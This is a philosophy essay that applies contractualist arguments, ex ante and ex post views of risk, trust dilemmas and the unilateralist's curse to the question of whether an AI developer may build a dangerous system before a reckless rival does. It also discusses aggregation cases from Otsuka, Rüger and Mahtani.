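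Fried's earlier paper, *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, somewhat helps the developer's case. She says we rarely know that risks of bodily harm are uneven, because we usually lack information about how one person's risk differs from another's.

The risk that AI kills everyone is spread about as evenly as a risk can be. If death were the only thing at stake, preemptive building would be one of the few real policies that improve everybody's prospects. But we know a good deal about how its other effects would differ from person to person. We can identify who is too ill to wait for a long testing programme and who lives in the rival's country. Among eight billion people, it would be surprising if nobody had good reason to prefer the rival. So Fried's doubt seems justified for preemptive building as a whole, even though it fails for the risk of death alone.

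The developer can then compare complaints instead, but the comparison may not justify building its system. Suppose again that the careful developer would test cures for two years while the rival would release them at once. The patient with one year to live has a life expectancy of 1,120 years if the rival builds and about 171 if the careful developer does, because the patient will probably die during the tests. The patient therefore loses nearly 950 years if the careful developer builds, while a young and healthy person gains only about 100. On the ex ante view, if these were the only options, the patient's complaint would prevail, and the developer would have to let the reckless rival go first.

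Almost nobody would accept that verdict, which resembles the result in Frick's larger mine. We could resist it by giving less weight to a person's later centuries, or by doubting that the rival's cures would work so quickly. It would be better to look for another option, such as releasing a few well-tested treatments to dying patients while the developer kept testing the rest of the system. If this were safe, the patient would have much less to complain about and everyone else would keep most of the added safety.

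## Asking what follows if every developer may do the same

So far we have judged one developer's decision by itself. But Scanlon's test applies to principles, so we also have to ask what would happen if every developer used the permission that the careful developer claims.

### Two principles for developers

A developer that wants to build could propose either of these principles:

- The loose principle: a developer may build a dangerous AI system if it believes that building will leave everyone safer than holding back would.
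- The strict principle: a developer may build such a system only if public evidence shows that building will considerably reduce everyone's risk, and only if no joint arrangement within the developers' reach would be better for everyone.

The careful developer in the running example satisfies the loose principle if it believes its own figures. To satisfy the strict one, it must also give others good reason to believe them and show that it and its rival could not both stop.

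The difference matters most when two developers reason in the same way. Suppose that A and B are equally competent, and that each person's risk of being killed by AI depends on what both of them do:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2% | 20% |
| A builds | 20% | 15% |

Here, two systems are safer than one, perhaps because each company's system helps to detect and contain failures in the other's. This is a generous assumption. If the second system only added its own risk to the first, nobody could justify building it.

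If B is certain to build, A can cut everyone's risk from 20 per cent to 15 by building too. The same is true of B if A is certain to build. So when both build, each can truthfully tell every person that its decision to build lowered their risk. Yet everyone faces a 15 per cent risk, when they would have faced 2 per cent if neither had built.

Usually A will not know what B is going to do. Let *q* be the probability that B builds. If A holds back, each person's risk in per cent is:

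20*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 18*q*

If A builds, it is:

15*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 5*q*

Building is better for everyone only when 20 − 5*q* < 2 + 18*q*, or *q* > 18/23 (about 78 per cent). It isn't enough for A to think that B will probably build. If B is as likely to build as not, everyone's risk is 11 per cent when A holds back and 17.5 per cent when A builds.

Overestimating how likely B is to build also adds more risk than underestimating it. Suppose A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to build when the true figure is 50. A builds, and everyone's risk is 6.5 percentage points higher than if A had held back. If A instead underestimates the likelihood and holds back when the true figure is 90, everyone's risk is only 2.7 points higher than if A had built.

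The more developers there are, the less likely each one has to be to build for A to reach the threshold. Suppose A has five competitors, any one of which could create the 20 per cent risk by building. If they decide independently and A thinks each is 26 per cent likely to build, the chance that at least one builds reaches 78 per cent. A could therefore conclude that it should build even if it thinks each competitor will probably hold back.

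### A problem of trust

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if A and B care only about people's safety, A does best to hold back when B does, because building would raise the risk from 2 per cent to 20. Both developers rank the four outcomes the same way, so neither can gain by betraying the other. Either could still build if it doubts what the other will do.

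Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with arguing that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing increases the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI.

The example would become a prisoner's dilemma if building alone brought A enough profit or power. Suppose A's owners would accept an extra 18 points of risk to their own lives to have the only advanced AI system in the world. They would want to build even if they were sure that B would hold back. Some owners may be like that, but they could not claim to be building in everybody's interest. A developer that relies on the ex ante argument claims to care about people's prospects, so it should want to hold back whenever it can trust the other side to do the same.

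The leaders of the main companies at least talk as though a lack of trust is the obstacle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that pacing AI development "is in everyone's interest". In September, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he and Amodei agreed on the need to slow down. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if the other leading companies did so in a way that outsiders could verify. If they all mean it, inspections would help much more than persuasion. Talks between the companies would help too, but Felstead (2026) warns that American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause.

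Companies that care only about profit might still show some restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI may advance beyond the level that safety research and institutions can handle. In the pattern of behaviour it examines, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. When the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far beyond the safe level, in which case both race. The model gives some hope of a slowdown without government action, and firms that cared at all about the harm to society would find it easier to keep to the pattern. But cooperation between level firms breaks down when they are far beyond the safe level, which is when everyone else most needs them to pause.

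### Who could reject each principle

If everyone accepts the loose principle and each developer believes that the other will build, both build. Each person then faces a 15 per cent risk instead of 2 per cent, and so has a complaint of 13 percentage points against the principle. It is hard to see how the developers' lost profits could outweigh this complaint.

On Scanlon's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can also object to a principle because of what would follow from letting everyone reason in the way it allows. The loose principle lets developers rely on their own confidence, which is like letting drivers decide for themselves whether they are sober enough to drive.

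An absolute ban on building would also fail if some developers were sure to ignore it. Suppose B will build regardless. Under the ban, A must hold back, and everyone faces a 20 per cent risk instead of the 15 per cent they would face if A built too. Each person has a complaint against the ban of 5 percentage points of added risk.

The strict principle avoids both complaints. It lets A build when the evidence shows that B will go ahead and that nothing can be done about it, but not when the two could agree to stop. It avoids the complaints mainly because it requires developers to look for a joint arrangement. Without that requirement, A and B could each publish excellent evidence that the other was building, satisfy the principle, and build.

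Some people would still have grounds to object to the strict principle. A might have to hold back because it could not reveal how it knew about B's plans, though an outside evaluator could help. If gathering the evidence took a year, B could get further ahead in that time, which is a reason to set a deadline for negotiations. Neither objection supports returning to the loose principle, because in the example wrongly building does more damage than wrongly holding back.

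In place of the unilateral commitment it dropped, Anthropic has adopted something that resembles part of the strict principle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes the company's firmest commitments depend on its competitors. Anthropic promises to delay an AI system that could, for example, replace its whole research staff in two situations:

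- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a system. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose A and B both adopt this policy, neither is ahead, and neither knows much about the other's plans or safety measures. Neither has the clear evidence that would commit it to waiting, so both may build without breaking a promise. The strict principle reverses the burden of proof by requiring a developer that lacks good evidence about its competitor to hold back. For any *q* below 78 per cent, holding back is also better for everyone.

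Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and a company may be more cautious than its written promises require, but competitors can't rely on what it might consider. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI thought it better to be honest about the limits of a commitment than to keep one that a company would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic would have less reason to trust them, and its policy would commit it to less.

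### When the most optimistic developer decides

A and B agree about how dangerous AI is. When developers disagree about this, one of them may start a race even if they all want only what is best for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose several people could each take a step that would affect everyone, and each decides by judging whether it would do more good than harm. Some will judge it too favourably and others too harshly. If any of them can act alone, the step happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it. So harmful steps happen too often, and more often when more people could act. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

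In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. Let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let the true value be −1, so the step is harmful by as much as a typical error. One person acting alone has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. For *N* people who judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is:

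1 − 0.84^*N*

That comes to about 50 per cent for four people, 58 per cent for five and 82 per cent for ten, even if none of them is selfish, reckless or biased.

Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much similar caution people need before acting alone. If a step's true value is as likely to be good as bad, and varies as much as people's errors do, each person in a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only on an estimate above 1. A developer that is the only one in favour of building should therefore take this as evidence that it has made a mistake.

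The model assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. The careful developer rejects this assumption, arguing that AI will be safer if it builds the technology before its rival does. But a developer can also be wrong about how much safer it is. If five developers are equally careful and each makes an independent error in judging itself, the one that most overrates its own safety will feel most entitled to go first.

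The curse and the problem of trust can then combine. In the example, an honest mistake by one developer is enough to raise the risk from 2 to 20 per cent. Once that developer has committed to building, the other can truthfully say that joining in will reduce the risk to 15 per cent. The loose principle permits both decisions.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar problem. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say that this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having come to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, which in the example means that his estimate of *q* was too high.

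They propose that people in this position share their evidence and, if they still disagree, defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. But they see a problem with letting only those who could take the step vote on it, because some people never acquired the means to take it precisely because they thought it was a bad idea. An AI company's founders would have a vote, but a researcher who had left the field because she thought the work too dangerous would not. The people who would bear the risk would also have no vote unless they too could build AI.

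One objection is that many people who acted alone against their colleagues' judgement now look like heroes. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes such cases. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little rashness did them good. A more direct answer in the case of AI is that a country can recover from a mistaken leak, whereas an AI system that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

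### Alexander's test for broken norms

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Deontological Bars?*, approaches the same question from a different moral theory. He considers people who try to bring about good results but won't break certain rules, which he calls deontological bars, even when breaking them would do good. His example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Far more people think they can tell when an assassination would help than actually can, so even the few who are right should refuse to carry one out.

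Alexander asks whether a rule of this kind forbids people to support the less irresponsible AI companies. He imagines one company whose product has a 90 per cent chance of "ending the world" and another whose product has an 80 per cent chance of "taking over the world". Supporting the second might make things better, but it seems rather like endorsing evil. He compares this to a Twitter poll question about whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard.

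To answer, he tries out several general rules:

- Act only as you would want everyone to act. This forbids assassination, but it would also tell Ukraine to abolish its army, because the world would be better if every country did so.
- Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army. But it would also let Alexander spread mild misinformation on his blog for a good cause, since plenty of people online already do so.
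- Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Ukraine may keep its army, because its enemies would certainly keep theirs. Alexander must stay honest, because other bloggers' misinformation does not doom him to lose.

He settles on the last rule, with some reservations. He doesn't know how badly a person has to be losing before the exception applies, and he notices that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has already broken down.

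Applying the rule to AI, he concludes that any norm against supporting AI companies is thoroughly broken, since the companies already employ tens of thousands of people and have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. He also sees no group holding back that supporters of the safer companies would betray. So he does not think they violate a deontological bar. But he admits that the same reasoning would justify the slightly less brutal guard in taking the job.

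His rule counts against the loose principle. It would be bad if every developer built, because the risk would be 15 per cent when it could have been 2 per cent, so a developer needs the exception to justify building. The loose principle lets a developer claim the exception merely by believing that its rival will defect, and the people Alexander worries about are eager to believe that.

The strict principle fits his rule much better, since it makes the developer prove that the exception applies. He considers whether a norm works now, while the strict principle also requires developers to ask whether they could repair it. A and B would both be following the responsible-sounding rule "Build only if the other will" whether both held back or both built. They need a further rule that leads them to 2 per cent instead of 15, and the duty to seek a joint arrangement provides one.

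The guard's case is harder. If his replacement would beat every prisoner ten times and he would beat them nine times, his taking the job improves each prisoner's prospects. Under the strict principle, he would first have to find out whether the guards could stop the camp by refusing together. If they could not, and if one fewer beating was a considerable reduction, the principle seems to permit him to take the job. A contractualist can resist this conclusion because the prisoners may object to the camp's contempt for them as well as to the number of beatings. This objection has less force against an AI developer, which does not aim to hurt anyone. But it suggests that people may still have legitimate complaints even when a developer lowers everyone's risk, public evidence shows this, and no joint alternative exists.

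Someone might instead try to rescue the loose principle by appealing to *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander. It argues that working for a dangerous company breaks a moral rule only if the person believes the company is likely to cause great harm. That rule would restrain the pessimists but leave the most optimistic developer free to build, and the unilateralist's curse gives us most reason to worry about that developer. One commenter answered that rules exist to coordinate people whose beliefs differ. That seems right here, since developers who agreed about the danger would need a rule much less.

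### Refusing alone

Developers often reply that one of them refusing would achieve nothing. In a statement reported in Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*, Anthropic said that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause because it would only change who was in front. Its Responsible Scaling Policy adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

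If B is certain to build, this reply is correct and even understates A's case, because A's refusal would raise everyone's risk by 5 points. But B can make the same reply about A. If we always accept it from both, neither stops, and everyone's risk is 13 points higher than it could have been.

A's refusal may also affect what B does. Suppose B is 90 per cent likely to build if A builds, which leaves everyone with a 15.5 per cent risk. Refusing is then better for everyone if it lowers B's chance of building below 75 per cent. A may have no evidence that B would respond like this, but it shouldn't assume that B will do the same thing either way.

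A can also offer to stop, under inspection, while staying ready to build. If B refuses and carries on, A will have much better public evidence that B will build.

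## When the harm falls on some and spares others

In the running example, the careful developer's system kills either everyone or no one. But much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on some people and spare others. A widely used system might give some patients fatal advice, or help criminals shut down a few hospitals. This would be a *scattered risk*. Ex post critics have their best cases here, because we can often be sure beforehand that somebody will die without knowing who.

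### One Californian or one leg

The philosopher Michael Otsuka devised a series of cases about such deaths, which Steuwer retells. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the American Midwest, where it will kill millions of people unless the government acts. One way of stopping it will release a hazard over Florida and cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Boca Raton, one of his legs. The other way endangers the 40 million people of California. Otsuka describes that danger in three versions:

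- *Dust*: a cloud of dust will kill exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition to react to it. Nobody knows who has the predisposition.
- *Wheel*: a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will spin at random and drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian.
- *Guns*: a gun in the sky points at each Californian. Each gun has a one in 40 million chance of firing, whatever the others do.

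In all three versions, each Californian has a one in 40 million chance of dying, as far as anyone can tell. Suppose a complaint against certain death has a strength of 100 and a complaint against losing a leg has a strength of 20. On Frick's ex ante view, each Californian's complaint then has a strength of 0.0000025. Bob's is eight million times as strong, so on this view the government should save his leg and let a Californian die.

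Otsuka thinks this is wrong in both Dust and Wheel, and many people will agree that a life matters more than a leg. Adding up 40 million tiny complaints would give the answer he wants, but it would also let enough football fans outweigh Jones, the man suffering electric shocks in the transmitter room. Otsuka points out that nobody experiences the fans' combined annoyance, whereas one Californian will suffer the full harm of death. Only our ignorance stops us from naming that person as we can name Bob. On Frick's view, we seem to divide a single death among 40 million people and then find each share too small to matter.

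Guns is a harder case for the critics because it may kill nobody. The chance is 63 per cent that at least one Californian dies, 26 per cent that at least two do and 8 per cent that at least three do. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau would give a future victim's complaint full weight only if we know there will be a victim, so she could object to Wheel without objecting to Guns.

Steuwer replies that the certainty that someone will be harmed is too easy to remove. Suppose a coin toss will benefit one of two people and harm the other. Someone seems sure to lose, but the coin could land on its edge and leave both unharmed. That remote possibility can hardly make the toss acceptable if it would otherwise be unacceptable.

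An ex post contractualist can avoid this problem by discounting. "The Californian who fares worst" has a 63 per cent chance of dying in Guns, so their complaint is 63, which still easily outweighs Bob's 20. On this view, the complaint shouldn't be discounted further just because that person could turn out to be anyone in the state.

Wheel and Guns both kill one person on average, and Steuwer argues that an ex post contractualist should find them equally hard to justify, since death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, denies that equal expected losses always deserve equal treatment. Suppose you must either shoot at someone with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. Zameska thinks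 you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justifications to actual people, and if you fired the revolver and the box was empty, you would have risked a real person's life for nobody's sake.

The same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it has a one in six chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska admits that this looks extremely implausible, but attributes this to the fact that contractualism doesn't add people's complaints together. In any case, the argument gives an AI developer no reason to discount the deaths of people now alive, because they certainly exist.

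### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger gives an example in which, on the ex ante view, you should have someone killed. A villain has put 26 hostages, named Ann to Zeta, in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. He will blow up all the boxes unless you tell him where to shoot.

If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die and the others will be unharmed. If he shoots at the heavy boxes, the glass will deflect the bullets, but the splinters will permanently disfigure the 25 people inside. Rüger values a healthy life at 10, a life with this disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0.

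If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. She stands to lose 10 and nobody else stands to lose more than 0.5. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is in the ordinary one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, and their prospects are:

- If the villain shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62
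- If he shoots at the 25 heavy boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain kills the person in the ordinary box, so on the ex ante view you should let the villain do it. Rüger finds no reason why sacrificing that person should become right merely because you can no longer see through the glass.

He also argues that the ex ante view reintroduces aggregation. His point is clearer if we vary the number of hostages. With 15 hostages, each has better prospects if the villain shoots at the heavy boxes, so on this view you should save the person in the ordinary one. With 21 the two options are equally good, and with any more you should let that person die. At 21, the other 20 hostages would lose 0.5 each, or 10 in total, which is what the person in the ordinary box would lose. A utilitarian who added up the losses would switch at the same point. Yet adding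 hostages doesn't change what each person stands to lose, which is still death for the person in the ordinary box and only disfigurement for each of the others.

Frick can reply that he never adds one hostage's loss to another's. Adding hostages lowers each one's chance of being in the ordinary box, which is a fact about that hostage's own prospects. This is accurate, but it won't reassure anyone who became a contractualist because the view rules out justifying a death by a large enough number of minor injuries. Frick's pluralism doesn't help either, because total well-being also favours the killing in the glass box case.

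Frick thinks a statistical victim has a weaker complaint because "we know that someone will die" differs from "there is someone whom we know will die". But when you answer the villain, a particular person is already in the ordinary box. Frick cannot easily treat that fact as decisive, because he would allow a vaccine that is useless to children with an unlucky gene if identifying them would cost too much.

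Rüger supports this point with an example of two vaccines, each of which is sure to fail a different thousand children. We don't know who any of them are, so we choose a vaccine at random. Then somebody repairs a database, and we learn from it which thousand children our chosen vaccine will fail. On Frick's view we should now switch to the other vaccine, because we still can't identify the children it will fail. Rüger calls this an unnecessary "second lottery". It would save one group at the expense of the other merely because somebody repaired the database for one group and not the other.

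### Deciding as if we knew

Frick's defence of the ex ante view relies on the claim that we can tell each person we did what was best for them, given the evidence we had. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that this is a poor justification when we know better evidence would have changed our minds.

In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both boys will get it. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve value at 0.8. The second would give one boy perfect sight, valued at 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to get the better result, so the second medicine gives each an expected value of 0.825. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, Teresa should therefore use the second medicine.

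Suppose Teresa thinks it is more important to help whoever would be worse off, at least when the amounts are like these. If she knew which of Adam and Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine for the other's sake. Since she would choose it either way, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it now. Their principle is that if we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, we should rank them that way before we know which state we are in.

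They also imagine that each boy has a guardian who cares only about him. If the guardians know no more than Teresa, both will ask for the risky medicine. But a guardian who knew the facts would serve a boy better. Teresa can't consult informed guardians, but she knows that one of them would object to the risky medicine and that she would side with him. So the approval of two uninformed guardians shouldn't count for much.

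Perhaps it is less unfair for Bill to end up with poor sight if he had an equal chance of perfect sight than if he never had a chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave this open. If it is less unfair, Teresa should count that when she compares the final outcomes, and it might be enough to justify the gamble.

The principle gives clear answers in Dust, in Wheel and in the glass box case, where somebody dies in every state of the world. It does not apply to Guns, because if Teresa learned that no gun would fire, she would gladly choose that option over harm to Bob's leg. Strictly, it doesn't apply to Frick's vaccine with its independent 0.1 per cent risks either, because there is a tiny chance that the vaccine saves every child. It would be odd to let the choice depend on that chance, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could sensibly ignore it. But they would then need to say how small a chance must be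 for us to ignore it.

### One person under two descriptions

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues instead that we should do what is in everyone's expected interests. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, he reasons, and dealing with a group may consist of many such dealings. This is close to Frick's argument from Ann to a million children. It is most convincing when we could treat people one at a time, as with the vaccine, and less so in the glass box case, where a single shot settles what happens to all 26 hostages.

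The meaning of "best for everybody" is also a problem. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani describes a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of a medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late. Penelope doesn't know whether Alice is Ms Smith or Ms Jones.

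She could give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive or split it between them:

| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Penelope's two patients, Alice and Belinda, are the same women as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. Giving the whole dose to the first arrival is better for both if Penelope thinks of them by their first names, but much worse for Ms Jones if she thinks of them by their surnames.

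Mahtani argues that always using people's ordinary names wouldn't avoid the problem, because we can give a name to anyone we can describe. If Penelope knew a great deal about the woman in the waiting room and almost nothing about "Alice" except her name, it would be strange to count only Alice's prospects.

Mahtani counts an option as better for everyone only if it is better under every way of identifying them. If one way were enough, we could nearly always invent descriptions under which each person is equally likely to be anybody in the group. Everyone's prospects would then be the group's average, and the Pareto principle would require us to choose whatever has the highest total, which is utilitarianism. Under Mahtani's condition, the principle no longer requires you to sacrifice the hostage, because shooting at the ordinary box is not better for "the person in the ordinary box".

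Steuwer adapts a case from Mahtani, who credits Hare with the idea behind it. A doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. She knows they have different diseases but not who has which. If she thinks about Deborah and Eric by name, a treatment that helps one disease and worsens the other may look like a good gamble for both. If she thinks of them instead as the patient with the first disease and the patient with the second, she can see that one will gain at the other's expense. Steuwer thinks the doctor should face this conflict, and that using their names would only hide it.

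### Whether the victim is already fixed

Steuwer uses objective probabilities where Frick uses epistemic ones, and calls his view *objective ex ante contractualism*. Its verdicts match Otsuka's in some cases and Frick's in others.

In Dust, the Californian with the predisposition is certain to die if the dust comes, although nobody knows who that is. They have a full complaint against death, so the government should sacrifice Bob's leg. The hostage in the ordinary box has a full complaint for the same reason. But in Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel spins. Each Californian really has only a one in 40 million chance of dying, so on Steuwer's view the government may save Bob's leg.

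He defends the distinction by imagining how the US president might address the victim. An apology to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" is meant for a particular person, who may even be listening, while an apology to "whoever the wheel kills" is not yet meant for anyone in particular. And if the government sacrifices Bob's leg so that the wheel never spins, nobody will ever be able to tell Bob whose life he saved.

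Steuwer adds that no Californian would have been entitled to make Bob lose his leg just to avoid a one in 40 million risk. So the person killed by the wheel can hardly complain that the government, which had no special reason to favour them, didn't do this for them.

The distinction also explains why many people object to a plan in a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Airmen at a base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. They could have doubled that chance by drawing lots. Half of them would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have survived. They rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks it would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes were short of fuel, since the pilots in those planes would take off with no chance of survival.

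One objection to Steuwer's view is that if the past fixes everything that happens, no wheel is truly random and every victim was certain to be harmed from the start. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Even if the exact positions of all the particles settle how a coin will land, the facts about people and coins do not, and those are the facts we deal with when we choose.

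Timing is a more serious difficulty. Zameska points out that once someone has spun a revolver's cylinder, the bullet is already in one chamber, and we are uncertain only because we don't know which. Suppose the wheel in the sky had stopped on its victim yesterday, hidden behind a cloud. On Steuwer's view, the victim would now have a complaint strong enough that Bob must lose his leg, but would not have had one before the spin. It is hard to believe that so much depends on whether the wheel stopped just before or just after the government decided.

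Steuwer's view also has some of the implications that made the ex ante view look bad. Under it, the government should still save Bob's leg even if the wheel dropped ten balls and killed ten people, because each Californian's risk would be only one in four million. Steuwer accepts this, but he allows that enough deaths could override what we owe to one person, just as many people think a large enough catastrophe can override a person's rights.

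### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to keep what is attractive in both views. He borrows an example from Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can clear the mine without setting it off, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. If you stay in bed, the mine will harm one labourer ten times as much as pneumonia would harm you. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of being injured and therefore a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, so you may stay in bed, but most people would say you should get up.

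Suikkanen lets the injured labourer complain about the injury at full strength and, separately, about having lived under the risk. In his Russian roulette example, Jones points a revolver with one bullet in it at Smith. If it doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him in danger. If it does fire, Smith can also complain about being shot.

In the vaccine case, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 has a very strong complaint about dying and a very weak one about having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of it. A child who gets Vaccine 1 has a complaint about a paralysed leg and another about having been certain to get it. Suikkanen says the Vaccine 1 child's two complaints can together outweigh those of the child who dies if we give enough weight to risk, and we can then choose Vaccine 2, as Frick does.

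However, the weight has to be very large. On Rüger's figures, the child who dies loses 8 and the child with the paralysed leg loses 2. To make up the difference, the complaint about the *risk* of paralysis would have to be worth more than 6, over three times as much as the complaint about the paralysis itself. It is hard to see why facing a certain harm should be so much worse than suffering it. Suikkanen is surely right that people can object to living in danger, but this objection seems too small to close the gap between the two views.

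### A release that kills eight million people

Suppose a developer can release an AI system that gives each of eight billion people an independent 0.1 per cent chance of death. Real harms would probably be less independent, since an attack on one hospital endangers everyone in it, but assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic. The release would kill about eight million people. Each person's risk would be about 180 times an American's lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, which Steuwer gives as a little over one in 180,000.

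If no rival is involved, the developer has to justify these deaths by the benefits to everyone else. For someone with 40 years left, a 0.1 per cent chance of immediate death shortens life by about 15 days on average. If the system would give each survivor three extra weeks, everyone's prospects would improve. The ex ante Pareto principle would then require the release, and eight million people would die decades early to give the others those three weeks.

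The ex post objection is strong here. A person who loses 40 years of life has a far stronger complaint than one who misses out on three extra weeks, and we know that millions of people will lose that much. The developer can reply that each of them might sensibly have taken the gamble, as people do when they drive or have minor surgery. This is a reasonable answer if the benefit is worth the risk to each person. But the developer could give the same answer if the release killed 80 million people and gave the survivors six more months of life, and at some point most of us would stop accepting it.

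Ex post contractualists who discount for the chance that nobody dies also face a problem. In one of Steuwer's cases, a pollutant will cause every Californian to lose a little finger, and a chemical that prevents this gives each of them a one in 40 million chance of dying. If the whole state uses the chemical, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies. If only Santa Barbara County uses it, with about 450,000 people, the chance is just over 1 per cent. An ex post contractualist might therefore forbid the state to use the chemical but let every small county use it, even though each person's risk would be the same.

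In the same way, a developer might release its system to ten people at a time. Each release would have only about a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone, but 800 million releases would kill about eight million people. The best reply is that contractualists assess principles rather than individual releases. A principle that permits all the small releases will foreseeably lead to as many deaths as one large release, so we should judge it by those deaths.

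#### When the rival would kill more

Now suppose that the rival will release a system with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of killing each person unless the careful developer goes first. The rival's system would kill about 16 million people and the careful developer's about eight million. Everyone's prospects are better if the careful developer builds.

The ex post objection is much weaker here, because millions of people die either way. *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (Steuwer 2021) sets out several versions of the ex post view. On one version, we consider only the person with the strongest complaint, whoever that turns out to be. That person dies whichever developer builds, so the complaints are tied. On another version, we consider everyone's complaints in each possible outcome. In practically all of these outcomes, the rival would kill about twice as many people. A contractualist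 who lets numbers break ties would tell the careful developer to build, and one who would toss a coin could not say that building was wrong.

The rival's danger justifies only the deaths that the careful developer cannot reasonably prevent. Suppose the developer could cut its own death toll from eight million to four million by leaving out a popular feature, and could still finish before the rival. If it kept the feature, nothing else would be gained from the extra four million deaths, and the ex post objection to them would be as strong as if there were no rival.

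#### Someone who would have survived the rival

Suppose the careful developer builds its system and Nadia is one of the eight million people it kills. If the two systems' risks are independent, she and every other victim had a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving the rival's system. About 7,984,000 of them would therefore have lived if the careful developer had not built its system, and about 16,000 would have died anyway.

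If Nadia could speak, she might say, "Your system killed me. If you had done nothing, I would almost certainly be alive. You saved other people, but that does not help me." A contractualist has to take this objection seriously, because other people's gains do not compensate her. Things did not go better for Nadia, so the developer can tell her only that they had been likely to.

It can also point to the roughly 15,984,000 people who are alive but would have died if the rival had gone first. Each of them would have had the same complaint against the careful developer for holding back. Nadia's complaint is only as strong as each of theirs, and there are twice as many of them as there are people in her position.

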